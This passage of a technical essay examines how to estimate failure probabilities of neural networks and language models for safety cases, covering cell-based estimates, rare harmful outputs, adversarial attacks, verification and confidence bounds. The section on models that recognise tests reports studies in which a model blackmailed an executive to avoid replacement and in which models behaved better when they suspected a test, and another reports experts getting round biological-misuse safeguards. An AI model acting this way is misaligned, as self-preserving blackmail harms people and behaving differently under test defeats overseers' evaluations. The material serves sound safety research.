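Braband and Schäbe then pose a slightly harder problem as a research challenge. An engineer receives a set of points in a plane, each belonging to one of two classes. She doesn't know how the points arose but has some control over how many she gets. The decision is safety-related and has a stated SIL, and she may use any classification method, including a neural network. Braband and Schäbe ask under which assumptions she can give a safety argument that satisfies a recognised standard such as IEC 61508, and how these assumptions could be checked in practice.

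Braband and Schäbe conclude that if nobody can answer this question for two dimensions, at least some kinds of learned component are unsuitable for safety-related use. They also mention that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. To apply this result, the engineer would have to justify the assumption that a continuous function separates the classes. Even then, the result guarantees only that a good network exists, not that training will find it.

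### Adding up small cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, took up the challenge with a set of points that Siemens had published for it. The points lie in a square with sides of length 1. The method has five steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two points of different classes, which was 0.004013.
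2. Divide the square into cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. Each cell should then contain inputs of only one class.
3. Estimate the share wᵢ of inputs in use that fall into cell i, by spreading the weight of each data point over its surroundings.
4. Draw random inputs within each cell and measure the share λᵢ that the network misclassifies.
5. Add up the results: failure probability = Σᵢ wᵢ · λᵢ.

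This is Pai's sum with cells in place of single inputs. Smoothness makes it practical because one point's label gives the correct answer for its whole cell, so the engineers can test any number of inputs there without labelling each one. If a cell contains points of both classes, they count every input in it as a failure.

The method depends on these assumptions:

- The correct answer stays the same within some distance of each input, and the data are sufficient to estimate that distance.
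- The data follow the distribution of inputs in use.
- In every cell, the network does better than random guessing.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
- The estimates of all the wᵢ and λᵢ are independent.

The distance in the first assumption is doubtful because it comes from the closest pair of points found so far and can only shrink as more data arrive. The cells were just 0.3% smaller than that distance. The third assumption is a more serious problem. Most small cells contain no data, and for these Dong and colleagues determine the correct answer by a vote among the network's own answers. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote returns the wrong answer and the cell's estimated failure probability is 0. The assumption rules out such cells, but a safety authority wants to know whether they exist.

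The reported results give some reason to worry about this. Dong and colleagues also tried two other artificial data sets, one sparse and one dense.

| Data set | Error on test points | Failure probability from the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.0083 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |

If the test points follow the distribution in use, their error rate estimates the same failure probability, so the two columns should roughly agree. For the Siemens data, however, the test points would suggest SIL 1 and the cells SIL 2. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the robustness of the networks. Unnoticed errors in empty cells could also explain them. This would fit the pattern in the data, since the gap is nearly tenfold for the sparse data and only 1.5-fold for the dense data, which should leave fewer cells empty.

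The 97.5% upper bound for the Siemens data, 0.004899, is barely above the estimate. It matches the stated formula only if the published variance of 0.000004 is really a standard deviation. If that figure is a variance, the bound should be about 0.0088.

### When a small change flips the answer

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 250 divisions per side, ten dimensions give about 10²⁴ cells, and a small image has thousands of dimensions. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the frequencies in this compressed space, and test only a random sample of neighbourhoods. This also assumes that the choice of neighbourhoods is the main source of uncertainty.

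Earlier researchers found that in common image collections, images of different classes differ by much more than the small changes used in robustness tests. The correct answers are therefore smooth, since slightly changing every pixel in a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows. A network's answers may not be smooth, however. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ordinarily trained networks made more errors on slightly changed images than on the original test images. Engineers can therefore apply an image's label to slightly changed versions of it, but they can't assume that a network that classifies the original correctly will also classify those versions correctly.

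Developers can make a network smoother by training it on images altered to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the failure probability that Dong and colleagues estimated, but the error on ordinary test images rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. Which network is safer depends on whether the altered images resemble those the camera will take. The estimate is for disturbances spread evenly over all small pixel changes, but real disturbances such as rain on a lens aren't spread that way, and an attacker would pick the most harmful changes.

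Formal verification can replace part of the smoothness assumption with a proof that the network gives the same answer throughout a region, but Dong and colleagues note that such regions are usually smaller than the cells they use.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Language models raise the same problem, because people send them billions of requests a day. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, named the task low-probability estimation. Given a model and a precisely specified input distribution, the aim is to estimate the probability of an output too rare to show up in random samples. They compared two approaches on small models that always choose the most likely next fragment of text:

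- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for how much more often the search finds them than random sampling would.
- Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the scores the model computes for possible outputs, then reads the rare probability off its tail.

Both did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same task for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and explains a weakness of one method that works with the model's internal values. The method splits these values into two parts for each input, then combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand inputs yield a million combinations. This is valid if the parts are independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated parts are independent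 if the values are jointly normal, but not in general. The estimate can therefore be biased for the same reason as in the two-class example.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider randomness in the answers instead. They asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

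To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal values to make an unsafe version that refuses less often. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. Suppose the original answers a question harmfully with probability 10⁻⁴ and the unsafe version with probability 0.2. In 500 answers, the original would probably give no harmful ones, while the unsafe version would give about 100. Their average weight is 10⁻⁴/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 10⁻⁴.

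This requires no assumption about the shape of a tail, but the unsafe version must produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the unsafe version rarely produces one kind, the samples will probably omit it and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues report that their method matches the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. The comparison excludes questions for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures.

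The estimates can also differ sharply even between similar questions. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions 25 times each without changing the meaning. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.28 in the worst rewording, about two million times higher. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, and 10,000 samples can't confirm a figure as low as 10⁻⁷. But direct sampling also found a large difference. With 100 answers per question, 11% of the original questions produced a harmful answer, compared with 61% of their worst rewordings.

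### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the riskiest query among tens of thousands from a test of a few hundred. They start with the probability p that a given query elicits the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent values tends towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type named after Emil Gumbel, for which

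ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

when ψ is large. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The value of −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Continuing the line gives about 0.002 for 10,000 queries and 0.017 for 100,000.

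Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type partly by analogy with how a model's errors decline with longer training. The analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel type, but it doesn't prove that it applies. They tested it on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal model to all the test queries instead of only the riskiest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

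| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 (about 50) | 2.4 (about 240) |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 4,500) |
| Chance of at least one unwanted output | 1.3 (about 19) | 2.5 (about 330) |

The log-normal model failed because it inferred the tail from ordinary queries, and it underestimated the riskiest query 72% of the time. Its average error in estimating the share of queries above a threshold grew with more data, from 3.3 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 4.0 with 1,000.

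The Gumbel forecasts were clearly better, but they are too rough to support a SIL, whose range spans only a factor of ten. For the riskiest query, 72% of them came within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but the probabilities were much larger.

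When Jones and colleagues plotted the highest probabilities from repeated sampling, many of the curves straightened out as expected, but not all. They warn that a fit to ten points is sensitive to chance and that a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the straight line begins. Their largest forecasts covered 500,000 queries, and they assumed that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test.

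Angell and colleagues forecast without fitting a tail. If F(τ) is the share of test questions whose risk is at most τ, they estimate the chance that n new questions include one with risk above τ as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They report accurate forecasts after randomly assigning 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to the test and 70% to simulated use. But rewordings of the same question ended up in both groups, so the simulated-use questions were not really new, and there were only about 2.3 times as many of them as test questions. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any risk above the highest in the test, and a forecast for a much larger number of users would have to cover those risks.

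## Inputs chosen by an adversary or shaped by the system

Suppose a network fails on one natural input in 10⁹. With a camera that delivers one new scene a second, it would fail about once every 32 years. An attacker with a copy of the network can run 1,000 random scenes a second through it and expect to find a failure within 12 days. A targeted search usually takes far less time. The attacker can then present that scene at will, and the frozen network will fail every time. The 10⁻⁹ failure rate is still correct for natural inputs, but it does not limit how often the network fails under attack.

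### The argument that an attack has no probability

Braband and Schäbe conclude that the concept of probability fails for attacks. Schäbe supplies the first premise of the argument, and Braband gives the other three in his paper on railway security:

1. A probability is the limit of a frequency, and such a limit exists only under stable conditions.
2. Targeted attacks don't occur at random, because someone chooses the target.
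3. Conditions aren't stable, because the threat can change at once when a new vulnerability becomes known. Records of past attacks are therefore a poor guide.
4. The vulnerability that the attacker exploits is a design flaw, so it is systematic too.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The fourth adds little, since all the faults of a frozen network are systematic, yet Pai can define its failure probability because the inputs vary at random. The second premise isn't sufficient, since insurers can predict roughly how many homes in a country burglars will enter next year, even though burglars choose their targets.

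Ladkin describes this instability in *The Notion of Security Risk*, which lists five levels for a vulnerability in a safety-related system: nobody knows of it, someone knows of it but can't exploit it, an exploit exists, there is a way to get the exploit into the system, and the exploit is installed. Until an exploit exists, the chance of harm is the natural one. After that, it depends on whether someone has the motive and the access, which can change even if the engineering doesn't. In Ladkin's example, a device that cuts off the current when electricity leaks malfunctions once a year by itself, but an intruder who reprograms it after every repair can make it malfunction once a day.

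Ladkin would rate the risk by the level a vulnerability has reached and the severity of the harm, without assigning a probability. This avoids guessing at attackers' motives, but an operator often can't tell the level because attackers rarely disclose what they have found.

Standards writers have tried to calculate the risk anyway. A 2015 draft in the IEC 62443 series, which covers the security of industrial control systems, scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied the scores and divided the product by a "tolerable" risk of 4. The draft later failed in a vote. Braband (2016) objects in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* that the scores only rank the categories, so a likelihood scored 4 need not be twice one scored 2. In similar schemes, scenarios with the same product can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost 1,000.

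Braband prefers a German railway guideline that sets a security level by grading the attacker. An attacker with medium resources and common know-how calls for security level 3 out of 4. The level drops by one if the attacker has to enter the site, would be traceable or could do only limited damage. Each level specifies a set of protective measures but not the probability that they will fail, so engineers can't enter the level in a fault tree next to the failure rate of a relay.

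### Measuring security by effort

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, keep probability but replace time with the attacker's effort. They do so because a system that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then

R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. Effort can include money, working hours and skill. An owner who wants the chance of a breach within a year also needs to know how much effort attackers will spend in that year, which Littlewood and colleagues set aside as a separate and harder problem.

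One example is an attacker who guesses among n possible passwords without repeating any. The system withstands m guesses with probability 1 − m/n. If it does, the next guess succeeds with probability 1/(n − m). With 10,000 passwords, this rises from one in 10,000 at the start to one in 1,000 after 9,000 wrong guesses. Under the 3/n rule, a clean record is a reason for confidence, but here each wrong guess makes the next one more likely to succeed.

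On this view, attackers do choose their targets, but a probability need not refer to a frequency over time. Attackers' changing behavior is still a difficulty. Littlewood and colleagues say that security never has a fixed operational profile, because attackers learn, abandon methods that don't work and invent new ones. But they aren't sure that this is decisive, because an owner who receives an unforeseen input is equally surprised whether a person or nature produced it, and they ask for experiments.

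*Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed with two experiments on measuring effort and reward. In *Security intrusion process* (1997), researchers recorded the activities of undergraduates attacking a distributed computer system. The paper proposes that attackers go through a learning phase, then a phase of standard attacks, then a phase of innovative ones. Breaches during the learning phase are rare and mostly luck. In a related paper from the same year, Jonsson and Olovsson found that the working time between breaches in the standard phase fitted an exponential distribution, as expected if breaches occur at a constant rate. Reliability formulas may therefore work while attackers use known methods, but they do not account for the first innovative attack. Students are also a poor model for a well-funded opponent.

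Attack frequencies are easier to estimate from large populations of computers. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) tested the common assumption of a constant intrusion rate on more than 260,000 computers. A log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions better than a constant rate did, and computers that had suffered more intrusions tended to suffer the next one sooner. So mass attacks can have measurable frequencies, contrary to the third premise, even though their rate isn't constant. A railway operator worried about a single targeted attack can't learn much from these frequencies.

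### Degrees of belief and games

Littlewood and colleagues also reject the first premise, because they interpret probabilities as degrees of belief. So a system's owner and an attacker can reasonably give different probabilities to the same breach. The owner may know the system but not which attacks will come, while the attacker knows which attacks she will try but not how the system will respond.

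*Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies degrees of belief to a hypothetical attack on a train control system. The analysts estimated how exposed each vulnerable part was and multiplied the estimate by 0.5, a factor they chose to represent an isolated system with moderate security. If they had chosen 0.05, each resulting probability would have been a tenth as large. They also tried two sources of vulnerability scores and got identical final probabilities. They attribute this to the number of conditions an attack has to satisfy, but a result that stays the same when the evidence changes gives a safety authority little to check. They left comparison with expert judgement and published railway studies to future work.

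Thomas (2016), in *Notions of Risk*, agrees that exploitation isn't a random process with a frequency, but thinks relative likelihoods make sense. For example, a break-in at your house is more likely after a mass escape from a nearby prison. Such comparisons can help an operator decide what to protect first, but they don't produce a number to compare with a SIL.

Someone who accepts all four premises can still use game theory to find the best result the defender can guarantee against any attack. Suppose an operator has ten networks whose failure regions don't overlap and picks one at random for each demand. An attacker who knows all ten networks, but not which one the operator will pick, can cause a failure with probability at most 1/10. Even a frequentist can accept this as a probability, because the operator's random draw provides a stable frequency. But guaranteeing one in a million this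 way would take a million such networks. The guarantee applies to each attempt and doesn't account for how often attackers will try.

Braband and Schäbe are therefore right about targeted attacks if they mean that natural test inputs don't support any particular failure probability. To get one, engineers have to limit what the attacker can do.

### Worst-case error under small changes

Researchers who study image classifiers usually assume that an attacker can change each pixel value by at most a small amount ε. The worst-case error is then

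Σₓ P(x) · max 1(x + δ)

where the maximum runs over all permitted changes δ, and 1(x + δ) is 1 if the network gives the changed image a wrong answer. This is Pai's sum with each input replaced by the worst input near it. P(x) is still there, because nature chooses the scene and the attacker chooses only the change. A worst-case error therefore still depends on a stable input distribution.

A simple classifier shows how far the worst case can be from the average. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by +1 or −1, adds the results and answers according to whether the total is positive. If every value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by about √3,072 · ε, or 55ε. If all the changes push the total the same way, it shifts by 3,072ε. For an image whose total is 332ε above zero, random changes flip the answer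 about once in 10⁹ cases, but changes that all lower the total can flip it when each is only about ε/9.

An adversary can make an ordinarily trained classifier get almost every image wrong with barely visible changes. Training on altered images helps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, compared with about 94% on unchanged images. A worst-case error of 26% would exceed even the loosest SIL 1 limit. The researchers also estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer clearly showed the original object. The assumption that a small change preserves the right answer therefore fails for some images, even when changes are this small.

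### What formal verification proves

An accuracy of 74% may be too high, because the researchers' search may have missed some failures. Formal verification may give a figure that is too low. Its simplest form replaces each pixel value with an interval and calculates, layer by layer, the interval in which each score must lie. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, no permitted change can cause a failure.

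A proof that compares the intervals in which the scores lie can fail even when the network is safe. Suppose the right answer has the score 2x and a wrong one has x + y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The first score lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.5 and 0.9, so the intervals overlap. But the scores differ by x − y, which is at least 0.1, so the right answer always scores higher. More exact methods can prove this, but their computing time grows quickly with the size of the network.

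In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) trained networks to be easy to verify. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8 steps, they could prove about 35% of test images safe. Those networks classified only about 53% of the unchanged images correctly, so training networks to be verifiable currently causes a large loss of ordinary accuracy.

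A successful proof covers one image and its neighbourhood. It doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a lot, or an image outside the test set. The proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer rounds its results. To claim that at most one future scene in a million is vulnerable, engineers would need about three million representative scenes, all of them verified, so the 3/n rule and its conditions apply again.

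Verification can do more if the system runs it on every image it receives and acts on an answer only after proving that every image within ε would get the same answer. If the attacker stays within ε, those images include the unaltered one, so the attacker can't have changed the answer. The share of demands on which the system acts on a wrong answer is then no higher than the network's natural failure probability. However, the system will often have no answer to act on. With De Palma and colleagues' networks, it would reject at least 18% of the ordinary images that the network classifies correctly, and an attacker could cause more rejections. This might suit a train that can stop safely, but not an aircraft that is landing.

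### The number of attempts on a language model

There is no agreed equivalent of ε for text, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For language models, the number of attempts is a more practical limit. If one attempt gets a harmful answer with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently causes a failure with probability p = 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least one failure is 1% in 100 attempts and 63% in 10,000. Angell and colleagues found the same effect when they repeatedly sampled Llama-3.1-8B without an attacker.

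Requests differ in p, and this changes the curve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For any single request, the chance of withstanding k attempts falls exponentially with k. But if enough requests have a very small p, the share of requests that withstand k attempts falls only in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. With b = 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves this share, so a model that withstands 100 attempts on half of all requests would withstand 10,000 on an eighth of them.

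A failure probability for a language model under attack must therefore be given for a stated number of attempts, as in Littlewood and colleagues' R(e) with attempts as the unit of effort. The formulas apply only to attackers who don't learn from refusals. For those who do, working time is a better unit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) uses it to compare two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later one. They found such a way in every system they tested. The result shows that the later model's safeguards took longer to break, but it doesn't give a probability that they will hold.

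### Systems that choose their next input

Inputs can also depart from the test distribution without an adversary, because a system's actions affect its later inputs. Suppose a network learns to steer by imitating human drivers, and it makes a mistake on one image in 10,000 when tested on recordings of human driving. A mistake during the test doesn't affect the next image, which was recorded while a human was steering, but a mistake on the road might leave the car half over the line, and the training data contain few images taken from that position.

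Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Let the network err with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and suppose that after its first mistake it never recovers. The expected number of mistakes in T steps is then about

ε + 2ε + … + Tε ≈ εT²/2

instead of εT. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and T = 100, this is 0.5 instead of 0.01, or 50 times as many. A network that recovers quickly stays near the lower figure, but recordings of other drivers can't reveal which case applies. Engineers have to let the network drive, in a simulator or under supervision, and count whole drives as tests. After any retraining, it may steer into different situations, so its input distribution changes along with its answers.

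### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The failure probability measured in the test would then be wrong for real use, even if the test inputs were representative in every respect except the signs that they belong to a test.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured whether models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, and a group of people reached 0.92. They asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

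In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour in a simulated company, where a model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This is only a correlation, since whatever made a run seem real might also have made blackmail more likely.

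In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions across 26 kinds of test fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers intervened on its written reasoning, increasing this awareness led to fewer covert actions and reducing it led to more. This is evidence that awareness of testing itself reduces covert actions, so some of the thirtyfold improvement may disappear outside tests.

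Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Outside testers at Apollo Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 voiced this suspicion so often in preliminary tests that they expected to learn little about its alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's system card for the model (2026).

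A cautious engineer assumes that the model never fails a test it recognises, so those tests add no evidence. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the 3/n bound is ten times higher, and if it might recognise all of them, there is no bound. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the share of tests in which it mentions a suspicion is a poor estimate of the share it recognises. Engineers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, or they can check a sample of the model's answers in service.

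### Guarantees for any sequence of inputs

Some methods give a guarantee without assuming anything about where the inputs come from. Gibbs and Candès (2021) presented one in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the system reports a set of possible answers and aims to miss the right one at a rate of α. After every demand, it adjusts its working rate αₜ:

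αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. An error lowers αₜ, which makes the next sets larger. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. If αₜ falls to 0 or below, the system reports every possible answer, so it can't err and αₜ rises again. If αₜ reaches 1, the system reports no answer, errs, and αₜ falls. So αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
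2. Adding up the adjustments over T demands gives αₜ's total change, which is γ · (Tα − number of errors).
3. This change can't exceed 1 + γ in either direction, so the share of errors differs from α by at most (1 + γ)/(γT).

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and 10,000 demands, the share of errors must lie between about 9% and 11%. This holds even if the frequency of hard inputs never stabilizes or an attacker chooses every input.

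The guarantee covers only the average error rate. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the system can make 12 errors in a row before it falls back on reporting every possible answer. If each of Pai's twelve images were one demand, the network could miss a whole sign without violating the guarantee. The method also meets very strict targets mainly by using this fallback. For α = 10⁻⁶ and the same γ, the margin shrinks to 10⁻⁶ only after about 100 million demands. One error near the target rate makes the system report every possible answer for about the next million demands, which doesn't help a driver decide whether to brake.

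Finally, the method requires feedback after each demand on whether the system was right. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock market volatility and election results, where the outcomes soon become known. A sign detector in service gets no such feedback about the signs it misses. If the operator notices only half of the errors, the method holds the rate of noticed errors to 10%, and the true error rate is about 20%.

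## Stating a failure figure in a safety case

Engineers can rarely prove that every condition behind a failure figure holds. The test inputs may be less representative than they look, or low sun may have hidden the same signs from the network and from the people who labelled the images. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include such doubt in the figure. They point out that a calculated probability of disaster applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability must also cover the possibility that it isn't:

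P(failure) = P(failure if the assumptions hold) × P(they hold) + P(failure if they do not) × P(they do not)

Suppose a component fails with probability 10⁻⁶ if all the assumptions hold and 10⁻³ if any of them is false, and the engineers think there is a 1% chance that one is false. The total failure probability is 10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and about nine tenths of it comes from the 1% chance that an assumption is false.

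| Chance that an assumption is false | Failure probability in that case | Total failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 |

More tests of the same kind barely lower the total. If the engineers run 30 million failure-free tests instead of three million, the figure under the assumptions falls to 10⁻⁷, but the total falls only from 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. They would do better to investigate the doubtful assumption, or to add a fallback that makes failures less likely when that assumption is false.

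The effect is largest for very small figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the reasoning has even a one in a billion chance of containing a serious mistake, the 10⁻⁴⁰ has almost no influence on the total probability of disaster.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated probability is already tiny, almost any other value is higher, so a mistake is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it. This is usually right for learned components too, but an engineer who deliberately tested on harder scenes than the component will meet has good reason to expect the true risk to be lower than calculated.

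### Where the 1% could come from

Ord and colleagues estimate how often mistakes occur in science generally. One statistical model of biomedical papers suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Studies of hospital drug charts imply errors in 1 to 2% of doses, and from this Ord and colleagues take it as a reasonable guess that risk analysts get about one simple calculation in 1,000 wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription.

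They also split the probability that an argument is sound into three factors: that the background theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculation is correct. For a bound from failure-free tests, the theory is the statistics of independent draws, the model is the claim that the tests resemble use, and the calculation includes counting the failures. If an engineer assigns these factors probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the argument has a 98.8% probability of being sound. Most of the remaining 1.2% comes from the chance that the model is inadequate.

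Earlier safety cases whose assumptions somebody later checked would be a better source than these frequencies, none of which comes from safety cases. Retracted biology papers, for example, are a poor guide to how often a test set fails to match conditions at an airport. With a uniform prior, 98 comparable safety cases without a false assumption would imply a 1% chance that the next case contains one. By the 3/n rule, claiming less than 1% with 95% confidence would require about 300 such cases. The poor results of classifiers on rebuilt test sets suggest that 1% is optimistic for a component whose test inputs were not sampled at random from actual use.

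A second argument can reduce the doubt but never remove it. If two arguments each support 10⁻⁶, and each has an independent 1% chance of being unsound, both are unsound with probability 10⁻⁴ and the total falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Independence is again the difficult part, because a road test and a simulation that use the same list of weather conditions will both omit any condition missing from the list.

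The engineers may also doubt their own 1%, then doubt their estimate of that doubt, and so on. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, discusses this regress as an "uncertainty escalator". For a single decision, though, the engineers can average over the possible values. If they think the chance of a false assumption is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, they should use 5.05%. This is about half the pessimistic value but about 50 times the optimistic one, so they can't safely choose 1% because it is midway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

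### When a confidence level becomes a probability

A bound with 95% confidence leaves 5% unexplained. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask what number an engineer may enter in the risk calculation for a whole plant. They treat confidence as a degree of belief. If an expert is confident with probability 1 − x that the failure probability is below y, and states nothing else, the worst case is that the component always fails in the remaining cases. The chance of failure on the next demand is then less than

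x + y − xy

If an expert is 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶, the worst-case failure probability is still about 0.05, because the remaining 5% doubt must be counted as certain failure. The 10⁻⁶ bound has almost no effect on the result. To justify entering 10⁻³ in the safety case, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴.

Successful operation quickly lowers the failure probability an expert can claim, because a component that always fails would already have failed. In one of the paper's examples, an expert with 99% confidence in a bound of 0.0005 can at first claim only 0.0105, but after 50 failure-free demands she can claim 0.000573. More successes cannot take her claim below 0.0005 unless she also believes the component might be completely free of faults, which nobody can expect of a neural network.

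The calculation assumes that the 50 demands are representative and that the testers notice every failure, so it can reduce doubt about the component but not about the tests.

Experts left such doubt unstated when they assessed the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software-based protection system originally had to achieve a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review found that 10⁻³ would suffice, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the hardwired backup, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. Extensive statistical testing later supported 10⁻³. But nobody had recorded how confident the regulators needed to be in 10⁻³, or how far confidence in 10⁻⁴ had fallen short. Some of the reasoning seemed to be that if people were fairly confident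 in 10⁻⁴, they could treat 10⁻³ as certain. The formula shows that this works only if "fairly confident" means more than 99.9%.

### A complete claim

Pai's sign detector may miss at most one sign in 5,000. A claim for it that includes its conditions might read as follows (the details are invented).

| Part of the claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| Bound | The component fails to confirm fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the No Entry signs that the aircraft approaches. |
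| Confidence | The confidence is 95%, based on 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. |
| Input distribution | Engineers drew the approaches at random from one year of recordings by the whole fleet at 40 named airports, at speeds up to 30 knots. |
| Frozen version | The claim covers one set of network weights, one confirmation rule, one camera model and one version of the image-processing software. |
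| Independence | Each whole approach counts as one test. The claim does not assume that images within an approach are independent. |
| Noticing failures | Two people marked the signs using airport maps as well as the images, and found all 100 errors that the engineers had planted. |
| Monitoring | Each year, staff check 5,000 randomly chosen approaches from service and compare the shares of night, rain and low sun with those in the tests. |
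| Withdrawal | The claim lapses if anyone changes the frozen version, if an airport outside the list joins the network, if a new sign design appears, if the share of low-sun approaches doubles, or if staff find four or more missed signs in a year's check. |

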